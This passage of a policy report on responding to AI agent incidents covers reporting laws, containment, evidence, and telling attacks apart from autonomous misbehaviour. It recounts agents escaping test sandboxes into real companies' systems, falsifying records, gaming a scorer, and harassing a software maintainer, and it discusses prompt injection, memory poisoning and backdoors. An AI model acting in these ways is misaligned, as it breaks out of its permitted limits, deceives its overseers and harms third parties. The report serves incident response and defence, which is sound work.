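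The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of several listed harms, including death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of legal protections for fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not depend on anyone's intent. The provider must report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. It must also investigate, but before informing the authorities it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The market surveillance authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a product off the market.

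This is one of the few schemes in which an authority must act on a report about an AI system's behaviour. The Act as adopted set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, to December 2027 or later for some systems, so the date needs checking in each case. The scheme applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. A pump-scheduling agent might qualify as a safety component of the water supply, but an office assistant that acquired the same passwords probably would not.

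The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Providers may follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code gives them two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code also lists loss of control over a model among the four kinds of catastrophic risk that providers must plan for.

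The Act gives the Commission powers, enforceable from August 2026, to demand information about such a model, evaluate it and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. The AI Office therefore has the clearest legal authority of any body in these three jurisdictions over a misbehaving model, wherever in the EU it is installed. But these are regulatory powers, and the Act does not put the AI Office in charge of emergency response. In July, the OpenAI agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than a day. A report that arrived on the fifth day would have helped an inquiry but come too late to help stop the intrusion.

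The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased prototype, so an equivalent intrusion into a European company might fall mostly outside the AI Act. The victim could still have to report it under NIS2, in which case the cyber authority would hear about the incident from a company that knew less about its cause than the developer did.

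### California and New York: a deadline for the developer

US states have gone further than the federal government in requiring AI developers to report. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Zhang and colleagues note that such state laws generally stand unless Congress overrides them, despite a December 2025 executive order.

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury
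- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The third and fourth recognise autonomous misbehaviour more directly than any federal statute does. The law also deals neatly with the problem of intent, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The potential harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

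The Hugging Face intrusion killed and injured nobody, so under these thresholds the deception category seems to be the only one that could apply. Agents falsified records and looked for ways to fool an automated scorer. But lawyers could dispute whether that amounted to subverting OpenAI's controls, and whether it revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that decided it did not would have no duty to report under this law.

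Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they instead have 24 hours to notify an authority, which may be a police or public-safety agency, that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". The developer therefore has to make an initial judgement about the incident's origin to decide whom to tell. A company that thinks an intruder has taken over its model will call the police, but there is no obvious authority to notify if it thinks the model acted alone.

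New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed counted a model's autonomous behaviour as a safety incident if no user had requested it and it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, and gave oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office will be able to collect reports and enforce the law, but it is not a technical response team.

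Neither state appoints anyone to direct the response. California's choice of recipient is promising because the Office of Emergency Services already coordinates responses to fires and earthquakes, but its tasks under SB 53 are to receive reports, review them and publish anonymised summaries. The slides for a NIST workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), treat reporting and response as separate functions and define reporting as formal notification to a designated authority. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, also says that "reporting is not response". It counts California, New York and the EU as requiring AI incident reports, and finds no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

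### Two federal attempts to name the category

Raunak and Cihon presented their two proposed categories, "AI under attack" and "misuse or malfunction", at the same May workshop. They planned to update existing cybersecurity guidance for the first and write new recommendations for the second.

The second category is broad enough to include a state that uses several accounts to run hacking operations, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions and an operational failure in critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face intrusion would also belong there, because the AI system carried out the attack. It would have had the same label if a foreign intelligence service had directed the same agents at the same servers, so the label gives an official little help in deciding whether to call the FBI.

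Another set of workshop slides, from the intelligence community's investment firm In-Q-Tel (2026), showed a different division, dating from 2021, which separates intentional incidents, such as backdoors and data poisoning, from unintentional ones. This is closer to the distinction between police work and safety work. But it counts "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional, along with user error and data drift (a gradual change in the data a model receives). It therefore groups an agent that evades its restrictions for days with one whose sales forecasts are out of date, although the two need different responses.

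NIST has since moved towards a third category without quite creating one. Its bulletin of November 2, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced a report on the workshop. SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's name since September for AI of every kind. The bulletin refers to harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", and the title of the May category did not include unintended actions. NIST leaves the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users to future work, and that would still not settle which agency leads.

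The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA creates a separate category, the "SI control incident", in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it, so an agent obeying planted instructions does not count. The guidance also defines a near-miss, in which such an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen.

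This fits the events at OpenAI much better. Responders would not have to prove that a model understood what it was doing, or wait for an outsider to suffer harm. The scan of OpenAI's research network on June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, would probably have qualified because the agents were working outside their assigned task and around the controls meant to keep them to it. NIST, NSA and CISA also usefully distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The July intrusion was both, so a response organised only around the victim's servers would have dealt with the cybersecurity incident but not the control incident.

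The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. One of its ten practices is to notify the government, but guidance cannot give an agency authority that it lacks. Congress or the president would have to do that, by extending an existing agency's role or creating a new body. Federal officials have a workable name for autonomous misbehaviour, but for now there is no designated federal lead for it.

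### Authority by origin

The table shows the position in December 2026. An incident can fall under more than one row, particularly before anyone knows its cause.

| Origin | Governing text | Lead body | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: attack | PPD-41 and computer-crime law | FBI for investigation, CISA for protecting systems, Director of National Intelligence for intelligence | Designated leads only for significant incidents, with no single commander |
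| US: accident | Laws for each sector | The sector's regulator | Little power over the AI developer |
| US: autonomous misbehaviour | PPD-41 if a computer network is involved; voluntary guidance of October 2026 | None designated; the FBI leads threat response by default in a significant cyber incident | Criminal powers depend on human intent, and nobody has the task of containing the model |
| UK: attack | Lead department rule and Computer Misuse Act | Sector's department for consequences, National Cyber Security Centre for technical response, National Crime Agency for serious crime | Several bodies to coordinate |
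| UK: accident | Lead department rule and sector laws | Sector's department and regulator | Little power over the AI developer |
| UK: autonomous misbehaviour | Lead department rule | Sector's department for consequences; probably the science department for the model | The AI Security Institute cannot compel developers and may itself have run the system |
| EU: attack | NIS2 and national criminal law | National cyber authorities and police | Authorities may hear only from the victim |
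| EU: accident | AI Act for high-risk systems; NIS2 for digital services | National market surveillance or cyber authority | High thresholds for harm, and an uncertain start for some AI Act duties |
| EU: autonomous misbehaviour | AI Act, with NIS2 for affected services | AI Office for the most capable models, national authorities for high-risk systems | Most testing before release is exempt, and no body has an emergency command role |
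| California: serious incidents of any origin | SB 53 | None; the Office of Emergency Services receives most reports | The developer chooses whom to notify in the most urgent cases |
| New York: serious incidents of any origin | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None; an office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee reporting | A 72-hour deadline with no designated responder |

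## What to do before the origin is known

Responders can do most of the urgent work without knowing what started an incident. They have to stop an agent that is copying customer records whether the cause is an intruder, an engineer's mistake or the agent itself. The UK AI Security Institute discovered its Mythos 5 incident on July 28, 2026 and contained it within about an hour, well before it could explain the model's behaviour.

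That hour is a reasonable target for an organisation that runs the agent and can switch it off. It starts at discovery, so it doesn't cover how quickly anyone should notice. OpenAI controlled its own agents, but on July 19 it didn't begin stopping them until five and a half hours after the alert. A victim has a harder job, because it can only shut the agent out and must find every account and machine the agent has reached.

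### The first hours for an operator, a victim and a duty officer

In the water company example, the duty engineer should first take manual control of the pumps and bring the pressure down, because cutting off the agent does not undo the settings it changed. The engineer should also write down when the company became aware of the incident, since legal reporting deadlines generally run from then.

The next step is to stop the agent. AI Investigations (2026), a draft online playbook, ranks the ways to do this and advises using the mildest one that ends the harm. The mildest is to revoke the agent's passwords, keys and open sessions at the services it uses, which leaves it running but unable to act through those accounts. The next two are disconnecting it from the network and freezing its process with the memory intact. Harsher measures stop more of the agent's activity but destroy more evidence.

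Revoking credentials may not be enough against a capable agent. The company can revoke only the credentials it knows about, and the OpenAI agents used some they had found in a public dataset. An agent that is still running may also try another route or tamper with its records. Unless the fault is obviously simple, the engineer should revoke the credentials and then freeze the agent within minutes, along with any others that share its server or memory. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, advises companies to list every machine account, key and delegated permission in advance.

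Once the agent has stopped, the operator should copy the records and start notifying people. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists three reporting practices: coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. It makes sense to start with the affected parties, because someone whose password the agent holds can change it at once. The first message should cover what happened, which accounts and addresses were involved and whether the activity has stopped. It should also state that the origin is unknown.

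The guidance's practices apply to uninstructed actions, so an operator who read it strictly would have to rule out an adversary, which could take days, before deciding whether to notify the government. NSA (2026) gives three examples of such incidents: agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data or exploit flaws to gain access. An operator who sees any of these should report it straight away and classify it later.

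A victim that does not run the agent should close the route the agent used, replace every credential it could have read and copy the affected machines before rebuilding them. The victim should then search its logs for names and addresses that belong to other organisations, and phone those organisations. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, found the name of an OpenAI server. SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a readiness quiz whether a company's response plan covers this case, a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request. The call will achieve more if the developer already has a channel for such reports, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend.

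A government duty officer usually cannot access the affected systems. The officer should first find out whether people are in danger, whether the activity has stopped, who runs the agent and who holds its records. The officer should then ask the operator, the developer and any cloud provider to keep those records, and alert security and regulatory contacts at the same time. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) set out standard procedures for this kind of coordination, but only for civilian federal agencies' own systems. The officer should record what the caller saw separately from what the caller suspects, because other agencies may later treat an early guess as a finding.

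### What to save before it disappears

Ezell and colleagues group the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, tools and information) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly). They also match each type of record to the causes it can reveal. The table below adds the question each record would help investigators answer.

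| Record | Later question | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Access and network logs, with timestamps and account names | Did the agent act, or did a person use its account? | All three |
| User prompts | Did the operator or a user order this? | Contextual |
| Documents, web pages and messages the agent read | Did an adversary plant instructions? | Contextual |
| Memory stores and records of what the agent retrieved from them | Did older material steer the agent, and could it steer a replacement? | Contextual |
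| Tool calls, with the replies and errors they produced | What did the agent do, and did it work around a block? | Mainly contextual |
| Full outputs and reasoning traces | Did the agent misunderstand its task or knowingly exceed it? | All three |
| Standing instructions (the system prompt), surrounding software and change logs | Did a recent update introduce the fault? | System |
| Exact model version and settings, including the random seed | Can investigators replay the incident, and who else runs this model? | All three, through reconstruction |

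The memory store, a collection of documents that many agents search before they act, is easy to overlook. In *When the AI lies to its own logs*, Fortuna (2026) warns that a poisoned document in the store can influence successive responses while leaving little trace in ordinary infrastructure logs. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recommends logging changes to plugins, the add-ons that give an agent new abilities.

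Some of this evidence exists only if somebody set up logging for it before the incident. RockCyber, a security consultancy, points out that a planted instruction sits inside the model's input, where a firewall log will not show it. It cites advice from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, to record prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to memory.

Other records are deleted after a set period. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers had agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI stored nothing by default. US defence contractors, by contrast, must report certain incidents within 72 hours and preserve system images and captured network traffic for 90 days, according to DC3, the Pentagon's cyber crime centre. An operator that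 uses a hosted model should ask the provider on the first day to suspend any deletion.

The copies should be stored where the agent's credentials give it no access. SANS asks whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no sign of tampering. This matters because some agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified parts of their records. Taking a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when copying it makes later changes detectable, but not earlier ones.

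### Stopping the agent without destroying the evidence

NIST, NSA and CISA list evidence collection as their fifth practice and shutdown as their sixth, but they recommend applying the practices continuously throughout an incident, so the numbering does not set the order. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) joins the two with "then", which might suggest that the agent should keep running while staff gather logs. Delaying shutdown for this reason would be dangerous because an agent can go on doing harm, as OpenAI's did during the delay on July 19.

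Stopping an agent usually destroys less evidence than people fear. A language model generally keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it resends the text so far each time. Saving that text takes seconds. Together with the model version and settings, it provides much of what a replay needs. A hard shutdown can still destroy temporary files, running programs, keys held in memory and any message boards the agents have set up. Freezing the machine and copying its memory preserves most of these.

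Freezing will not always work, because the agents may be spread over machines the operator does not control, or the pumps may be about to burst a main. In such cases, the engineer should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence.

Responders can also shut down too much. Japan AISI, the national AI safety institute, warns that organisations unable to see how far an incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. A water company, for example, could shut down every pump because one scheduling agent misbehaved. Saul recommends drawing up a decision tree in advance that shows what staff can isolate without halting the service, and the likely consequences of doing nothing.

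Somebody also needs the authority to act at night and on weekends. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the October guidance calls for executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project after learning of the risks. That is sensible for a restart, but it could badly delay a pause. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA now urges advance authorisation. The simplest arrangement is to let the duty engineer pause any agent alone and to require an executive's approval to restart it, because a wrong restart can repeat the incident, while an unnecessary pause means a few hours of manual work.

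Incident response playbooks seem to be good value. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked them third for cost-effectiveness among the security work still to be done.

### Choices that depend on the origin

Police and intelligence officers sometimes leave an intruder's access open to learn who the intruder is and what else they control. If the incident is an attack, closing the access may lose that chance and warn the intruder to switch to another way in. If the agent is acting by itself, there is no intruder to identify, and watching gives the agent more time to do harm. Agents also move quickly, as they did inside Hugging Face. Responders should therefore cut off the live system by default. If a security agency wants to watch, it can use an isolated copy with fake data and worthless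 credentials.

If the incident is an attack, early public disclosure may help the intruder hide. But if the cause is a fault or the model's own behaviour, other organisations running the same software need a warning. A compromise is to warn affected parties privately at once and publish only established facts. *Avoid "PR Spin" in IT/OT Outages, CISA Advises* (Alger, 2026) describes September advice from CISA and the FBI to start with a factual summary and avoid marketing language. A statement that names a culprit too early is hard to withdraw, especially if the supposed culprit is a foreign government.

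Restarting the agent is reasonable after an accident, once someone has corrected the bad setting. After an attack, restarting may let the intruder back in, and after autonomous misbehaviour, the model may misbehave again. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again soon after tests resumed on July 7. The October guidance recommends verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. Meanwhile, the water company's engineers can keep the water running by operating the pumps by hand or with the previous scheduling software, so if the cause turns out to be a typing error, the company will have lost only some staff time.

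The agent's developer may be the only organisation that can recognise the behaviour, supply missing records and stop other copies. Waiting to call the developer therefore does the most harm when the model has misbehaved or the developer's own test caused the incident. But an intruder may be inside the developer's systems and learn of the investigation, or the developer may protect its own interests. The operator can reduce both risks by copying its own evidence first, then telephoning a known security contact. It should first ask the developer to preserve the records and stop any related activity, and can ask for an explanation later.

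Using an AI model to read the logs can save days, as Hugging Face found, but using the model involved in the incident is risky. It will probably do well enough if the incident was a simple accident. If an attacker planted instructions, they may be in the logs and could mislead the model again. If the model misbehaved, it may also mislead the investigators, a possibility METR could not rule out in its own inquiry. A different developer's model is a better choice. Planted text could mislead that model too, so it should work on copies of the logs, without tools or internet access, while people check a sample of its findings.

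The substitute has to be ready before an incident. SANS asks whether a company could switch to computing capacity it controls, without going through procurement, if its model provider refused its files during an incident, as happened to Hugging Face. If it cannot, its staff may have to choose between a slow manual review and the model they have reason to distrust.

### Checklist for the first hours

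1. Make people and equipment safe, and note the time of discovery.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials, disconnect it and freeze it. Cut the power if that fails.
3. Copy the records in the table to a place the agent cannot reach, starting with anything a restart would erase.
4. Ask the developer and cloud provider to stop related activity and suspend deletion.
5. Warn affected parties, then notify the government, stating that the origin is unknown.
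6. Keep the service running without the agent, and restart the agent only after testing its containment.
7. Have people and an uninvolved model analyse copies of the logs.

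## Finding out who ran the system and who instructed it

Investigators use the records from the first hours to trace the activity to a model, a customer account and an operator. They then have to find out whether anyone told the system to do what it did. Identifying the operator is not enough to establish this, because a reputable company's agent may have been following hidden instructions from a stranger.

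The water company already knows whose agent changed the pump settings, so it can start by looking for an instruction. The victim of someone else's agent has much less information and may first have to find out who ran it.

### What the victim sees and what the provider sees

A victim can collect the network addresses the agent used, the credentials it presented, the timing of its actions and traces left by its tools. Each of these clues can mislead. An address may belong to a rented server or an earlier victim, and a stolen password identifies only the person it was stolen from. Thousands of requests a minute suggest software, but ordinary attack scripts can be that fast too.

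*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 expert interviews to rate 12 kinds of evidence that outsiders could use to detect an AI system operating beyond human control. It rates continuous, inhumanly fast activity low because such activity is easy to mimic. The experts put more trust in what the system did, such as doing far more than its task required or applying state-level skill to a trivial goal. These ratings are informed opinion, and nobody has yet validated them against real incidents.

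Bollinger and colleagues also rate network traffic to model providers highly, because an agent that uses a hosted model must keep sending it requests. The victim usually cannot see this traffic, but the cloud company running the agent's servers may be able to.

The provider, the company that hosts the model, has nearly the opposite view. Its logs normally link each prompt and response to an account and a time, and show how heavily the account used the model. But it sees only what passes to and from the model, so it can't easily tell which of its many sessions did the damage. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI connected the two sides only after comparing stolen credentials.

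If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, investigators have no provider to ask and need to seize those machines or find a leak. The security firm Trend Micro, for example, used leaked conversations with an AI agent to establish that a group it tracks had compromised six government bodies in Mexico between December 27, 2025 and January 4, 2026.

### Searching a provider's logs for a marker

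*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect what the victim sees to the provider's records. An authorised body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker in something the agent will read and notes when the agent reads it. It then asks model providers to search their logs for the marker within a narrow window around that time. A match identifies a session and an account.

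The simplest marker is a unique string, such as an invented reference code in a customer-support message. An operator who wants to stay hidden can remove or reword such strings before they reach the model. If the operator might do this, the authority instead plants a secret combination of broader features, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. The provider uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of these features. An operator who filters them all out also loses information that the agent needs for its task.

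Chocron and colleagues tested the method on synthetic conversations, web pages and 15 hacking challenges. They recovered every unique code they had planted in the conversations and challenges. On web pages, the software that prepares a page for the model sometimes removed the code. When they planted five features instead of a code, the search found 96% to 97% of marked sessions in all three settings. It also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations, 3.6% of unmarked hacking sessions and 10.6% of unmarked web pages.

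At a large provider with 10,000 conversations under way during the search window, a 1.5% false-match rate would implicate about 150 innocent ones. A stricter setting with nine features cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 in 10,000, but missed a fifth of the marked conversations. A match on features, which is much weaker evidence than a match on a unique code, therefore justifies further investigation but not naming a suspect.

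A well-informed operator can also defeat the feature search in some settings. When a simulated operator knew the full list of possible features and rewrote any it found, detection fell from 96% to 19% in conversations, but only from 97% to 94% on web pages. The web and hacking results may be somewhat inflated, because the marked samples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more material.

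The method works only for hosted models, and only if the provider keeps logs and cooperates. The agent must also have read the marker, but a victim that followed the advice to cut off a live agent at once could still use the method. Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long piece of text can serve as a marker if it is unique within the search window, so the victim could supply an unusual error message or file listing that its server had already sent to the agent. This is a good reason to save the server's replies as well as the agent's requests.

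Even a certain match identifies only an account, and the account's owner may not be the person responsible. Someone else may have stolen the account, or hijacked an agent whose owner knows nothing about the incident.

### Where an adversary's instruction can hide

Investigators should first look for an instruction in the prompts, reading everything the operator and other agents sent. They should preferably use the provider's copy of the log, because an operator can edit its own. If a complete log contains no order to do harm, a direct command is unlikely. But a harmful purpose may be visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes operators who claimed to be doing defensive security testing and divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Investigators therefore need the account's whole history,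 including sessions that seem harmless.

An adversary who does not control the account may have planted text in a document, web page or email that the agent read. Investigators can check for this by collecting the exact versions the agent saw, searching them for instructions, and rerunning the agent without the suspect text. A fresh copy of a web page is a poor substitute because the page may have changed. A negative result is fairly strong evidence against planted text if the record of what the agent read is complete and people have examined it. Automated filters alone are less reliable because a planted instruction may look like ordinary company policy.

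Stored memory is harder to rule out as the source of an instruction. *DriftGuard* (2026) reviews attacks in which a planted memory stays dormant until a sensitive topic or a later session activates it, so a search limited to the day of the incident can miss it. Reading the memories may not reveal the attack either. In *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, one model's poisoned memories supported the attacker's goal in only 59% to 69% of relevant queries, depending on the type of attack.

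A better check is to remove a memory, rerun the agent and see whether the behaviour stops. This takes a separate rerun for every suspected memory. *MemAudit* (2026) reduces the work by ranking memories by their causal effect on the harm and how anomalous they look. In its tests, removing the memories it flagged made attacks substantially less successful. But deleting a poisoned memory may change nothing if the agent has already written its effects into new entries, as *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes. And if two memories can each cause the behaviour, removing them one at a time will wrongly rule out both.

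Poisoned training data can make a model behave differently only in response to a particular phrase or situation. The developer can check for this by searching the data, comparing the model with earlier versions and testing suspected triggers, but most victims and operators cannot. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the data was not poisoned, because nobody can read a modern training set in full and tests will miss the behaviour if they don't include the right trigger.

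Investigators can check for altered weights by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the running model with that of the developer's original. If the fingerprints match, almost certainly nobody has altered that copy since its release, though the training data could have been poisoned or the model tampered with before then. If they differ, investigators still need to find out why, since legitimate customisation and compression also change the weights.

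Investigators can prove compromise by finding one planted instruction that demonstrably changed the agent's behaviour, but to rule it out they must check every place an instruction could be. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* similarly argues that one successful path can establish an attack, but a full recovery must deal with every place where the influence could become active again. A useful negative finding therefore lists what investigators checked and what they didn't. A duty officer learns much more from "No planted instructions found in the prompts, documents or memory since June 1; training data not checked" than from "no sign of compromise".

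### Poisoned memory that looked like a faulty model

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* also warns that legitimate memories can become unsafe when an agent reuses them in new circumstances. A memory that caused harm therefore doesn't prove there was an attacker, and investigators have to find out who or what wrote it. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite mistake, in which an attacker had planted the memory and investigators blamed the model.

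In one study, researchers built a system of three agents that wrote business reports and shared a store of documents. In each test, they added one document that looked like company policy but led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules prohibited. Of 70 such documents, 65 caused violations without triggering either of the two safety filters that the study treated as its main test. One of those filters had been trained specifically to recognise poisoned memory.

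Ahad and colleagues then applied three existing methods for diagnosing agent failures to 64 cases in which they knew the document was responsible. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. Their abstract says the attribution system "confidently blamed the model" in all 64 cases, but this is true of only one method. They argue that a company with an ambiguous result would retrain the model by default, but they did not test how companies respond.

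The study also offers a mathematical proof that a poisoned memory and a misaligned model can produce identical session logs, which is a good reason not to diagnose misalignment from behaviour alone. Investigators can still examine the memory store and ask who uploaded each document. In 59 of the 65 successful cases, the model cited the planted document as its authority in its reasoning trace. Anyone who read the trace and asked where that document came from would have had a strong lead.

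Removing documents and rerunning the system identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 scenarios where the harm could be reproduced, and raised no false alarms in 14 clean ones. In the three scenarios where this failed, the model continued to include patient identifiers after the planted document was removed, apparently because of clinical vocabulary in its own saved reports. An investigator could easily have taken that as proof that the document had not caused the harm.

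These conditions were favourable because the harm was easy to repeat and a single document caused it. A break-in is harder to rerun because the target's servers will have changed, and investigators cannot repeat it against the real victim. The experiments also used fairly small models and mostly one software framework, so the result of 21 out of 24 may not carry over to other systems.

### When a state's agent resembles an unsupervised one

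In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers used Claude, which carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved important steps, such as the move from scanning a network to breaking in. In one example, Anthropic estimates that the model worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

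A victim would have seen almost none of that human involvement. Its logs would contain rapid scanning, password testing and database searches, mostly done with standard security tools. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face without orders left similar evidence. A pause before a break-in might mean a person was approving the next step, but an agent may also pause while it waits for a tool or a reply.

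Anthropic could tell the difference because it had the prompts and accounts. Its evidence that humans directed the campaign is therefore strong, although the company could see only their use of Claude. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report does not give the evidence for this. Outside readers have good grounds for calling the campaign an attack, but weaker grounds for judging whether a government was behind it.

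The operation against Taiwan took place over four days in July 2026 and became public in August. According to a CNN story, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a system of up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records. The story describes the agents as deciding what to do next without human intervention, while Taiwan's digital ministry described a hybrid operation in which hackers combined conventional methods with AI agents. Under either description, the operation was an attack, because people had built the system to break into other people's computers.

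*Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents also moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. It draws on research by Dream, the Israeli firm that discovered the operation. The public clues to who was behind the operation are mainly linguistic. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that communications linked to the hacking tool were in Simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, while the stolen data were in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan. Experts told CNN that the instigator, "whether public or private", was probably linked to China. Neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm where the operation originated.

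That caution seems right. The communications are good evidence that humans set up the operation, and the language they were written in is moderate evidence of where those people came from. But many people outside the Chinese government write Simplified Chinese, and an attacker can plant misleading text. The choice of a lead agency depends first on whether people directed the agents, and investigators can establish that before they identify those people's employer.

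The scale of an attack is now a weaker clue to state involvement, because one person can run a large campaign with AI agents. In November 2026, *BOSSAI*, by the security firm Acronis, described how one operator had used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in September, according to *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026). One of the signs favoured by the experts in *Signals in the Noise*, state-level skill applied to a trivial goal, is also weaker now, since that skill may come from an amateur with a capable model.

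### The anonymous operator in the matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI contributors. Shambaugh could see the agent's accounts and posts, but not who ran it or what instructions it had.

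Someone later came forward anonymously as the operator, described the agent as an experiment and denied telling it to write the post. This person said the agent had switched between several companies' models, so no single provider saw all of its activity. They also released what was supposedly the agent's personality file, which encouraged it to push back and not back down.

If the operator is truthful in denying having ordered the post, this was autonomous misbehaviour, perhaps made more likely by a careless personality file. It was an attack if the operator did order the post, because a person would then have used an AI tool to harass someone. The denial is weak evidence, since an operator who had ordered the post would have reason to deny it and could have edited the file before releasing it. The complete prompts from each provider could probably settle the question, but they are not public.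 Autonomous misbehaviour is a reasonable working judgement, held with low confidence.

### What each finding suggests

| Finding | Origin it favours | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's prompts choose the target or approve harmful steps | Attack | Someone may have stolen the operator's account |
| A planted instruction matches the agent's actions, which stop in a rerun without it | Attack, through compromise | A fault may have exposed the agent to the text, making the origin mixed |
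| The behaviour depends on a memory from the agent's ordinary work | Accident or autonomous misbehaviour | An outsider may have supplied the material behind the memory |
| Complete prompts, documents and memory contain no harmful instruction | Accident or autonomous misbehaviour | Training data and weights may remain unchecked |
| The running weights differ from the developer's original | Attack, if nobody authorised the change | Customisation and compression also alter weights |
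| A wrong setting fully explains the action, and the agent bypassed no restriction | Accident | An intruder may have changed the setting |
| The agent repeatedly worked around restrictions that its instructions told it to respect | Autonomous misbehaviour | Hidden instructions can produce the same behaviour |
| The agent used great skill for a trivial goal | Autonomous misbehaviour, weakly | A lone operator may have had a capable model |
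| The operator's own files contain plans for the intrusion | Attack | Language in the files does not show that a government gave the orders |
| The activity was continuous and inhumanly fast | None | Speed shows only that software was involved |

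## Finding out why the system acted

If investigators search the prompts, documents and memory and find no order to do harm, they still have to decide between an accident and autonomous misbehaviour. A wrong setting can play a part in both. If the water company's agent raised the pressure simply because someone had pasted in the wrong limits, that was an accident. If it had good reason to doubt the limits but carried on because that helped it finish its task, that was misbehaviour, and the wrong setting only made it possible. Anthropic had to make this judgement about its own models in 2026, and it changed its mind within six weeks.

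On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs for cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet. It found three incidents the next day and, in August, a fourth that dated from January. In each, Anthropic had told a model that it had no internet access and asked it to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company's network. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models got into real organisations' systems.

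| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used a password leaked by a security firm that installed it | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's | Real, but part of the exercise |
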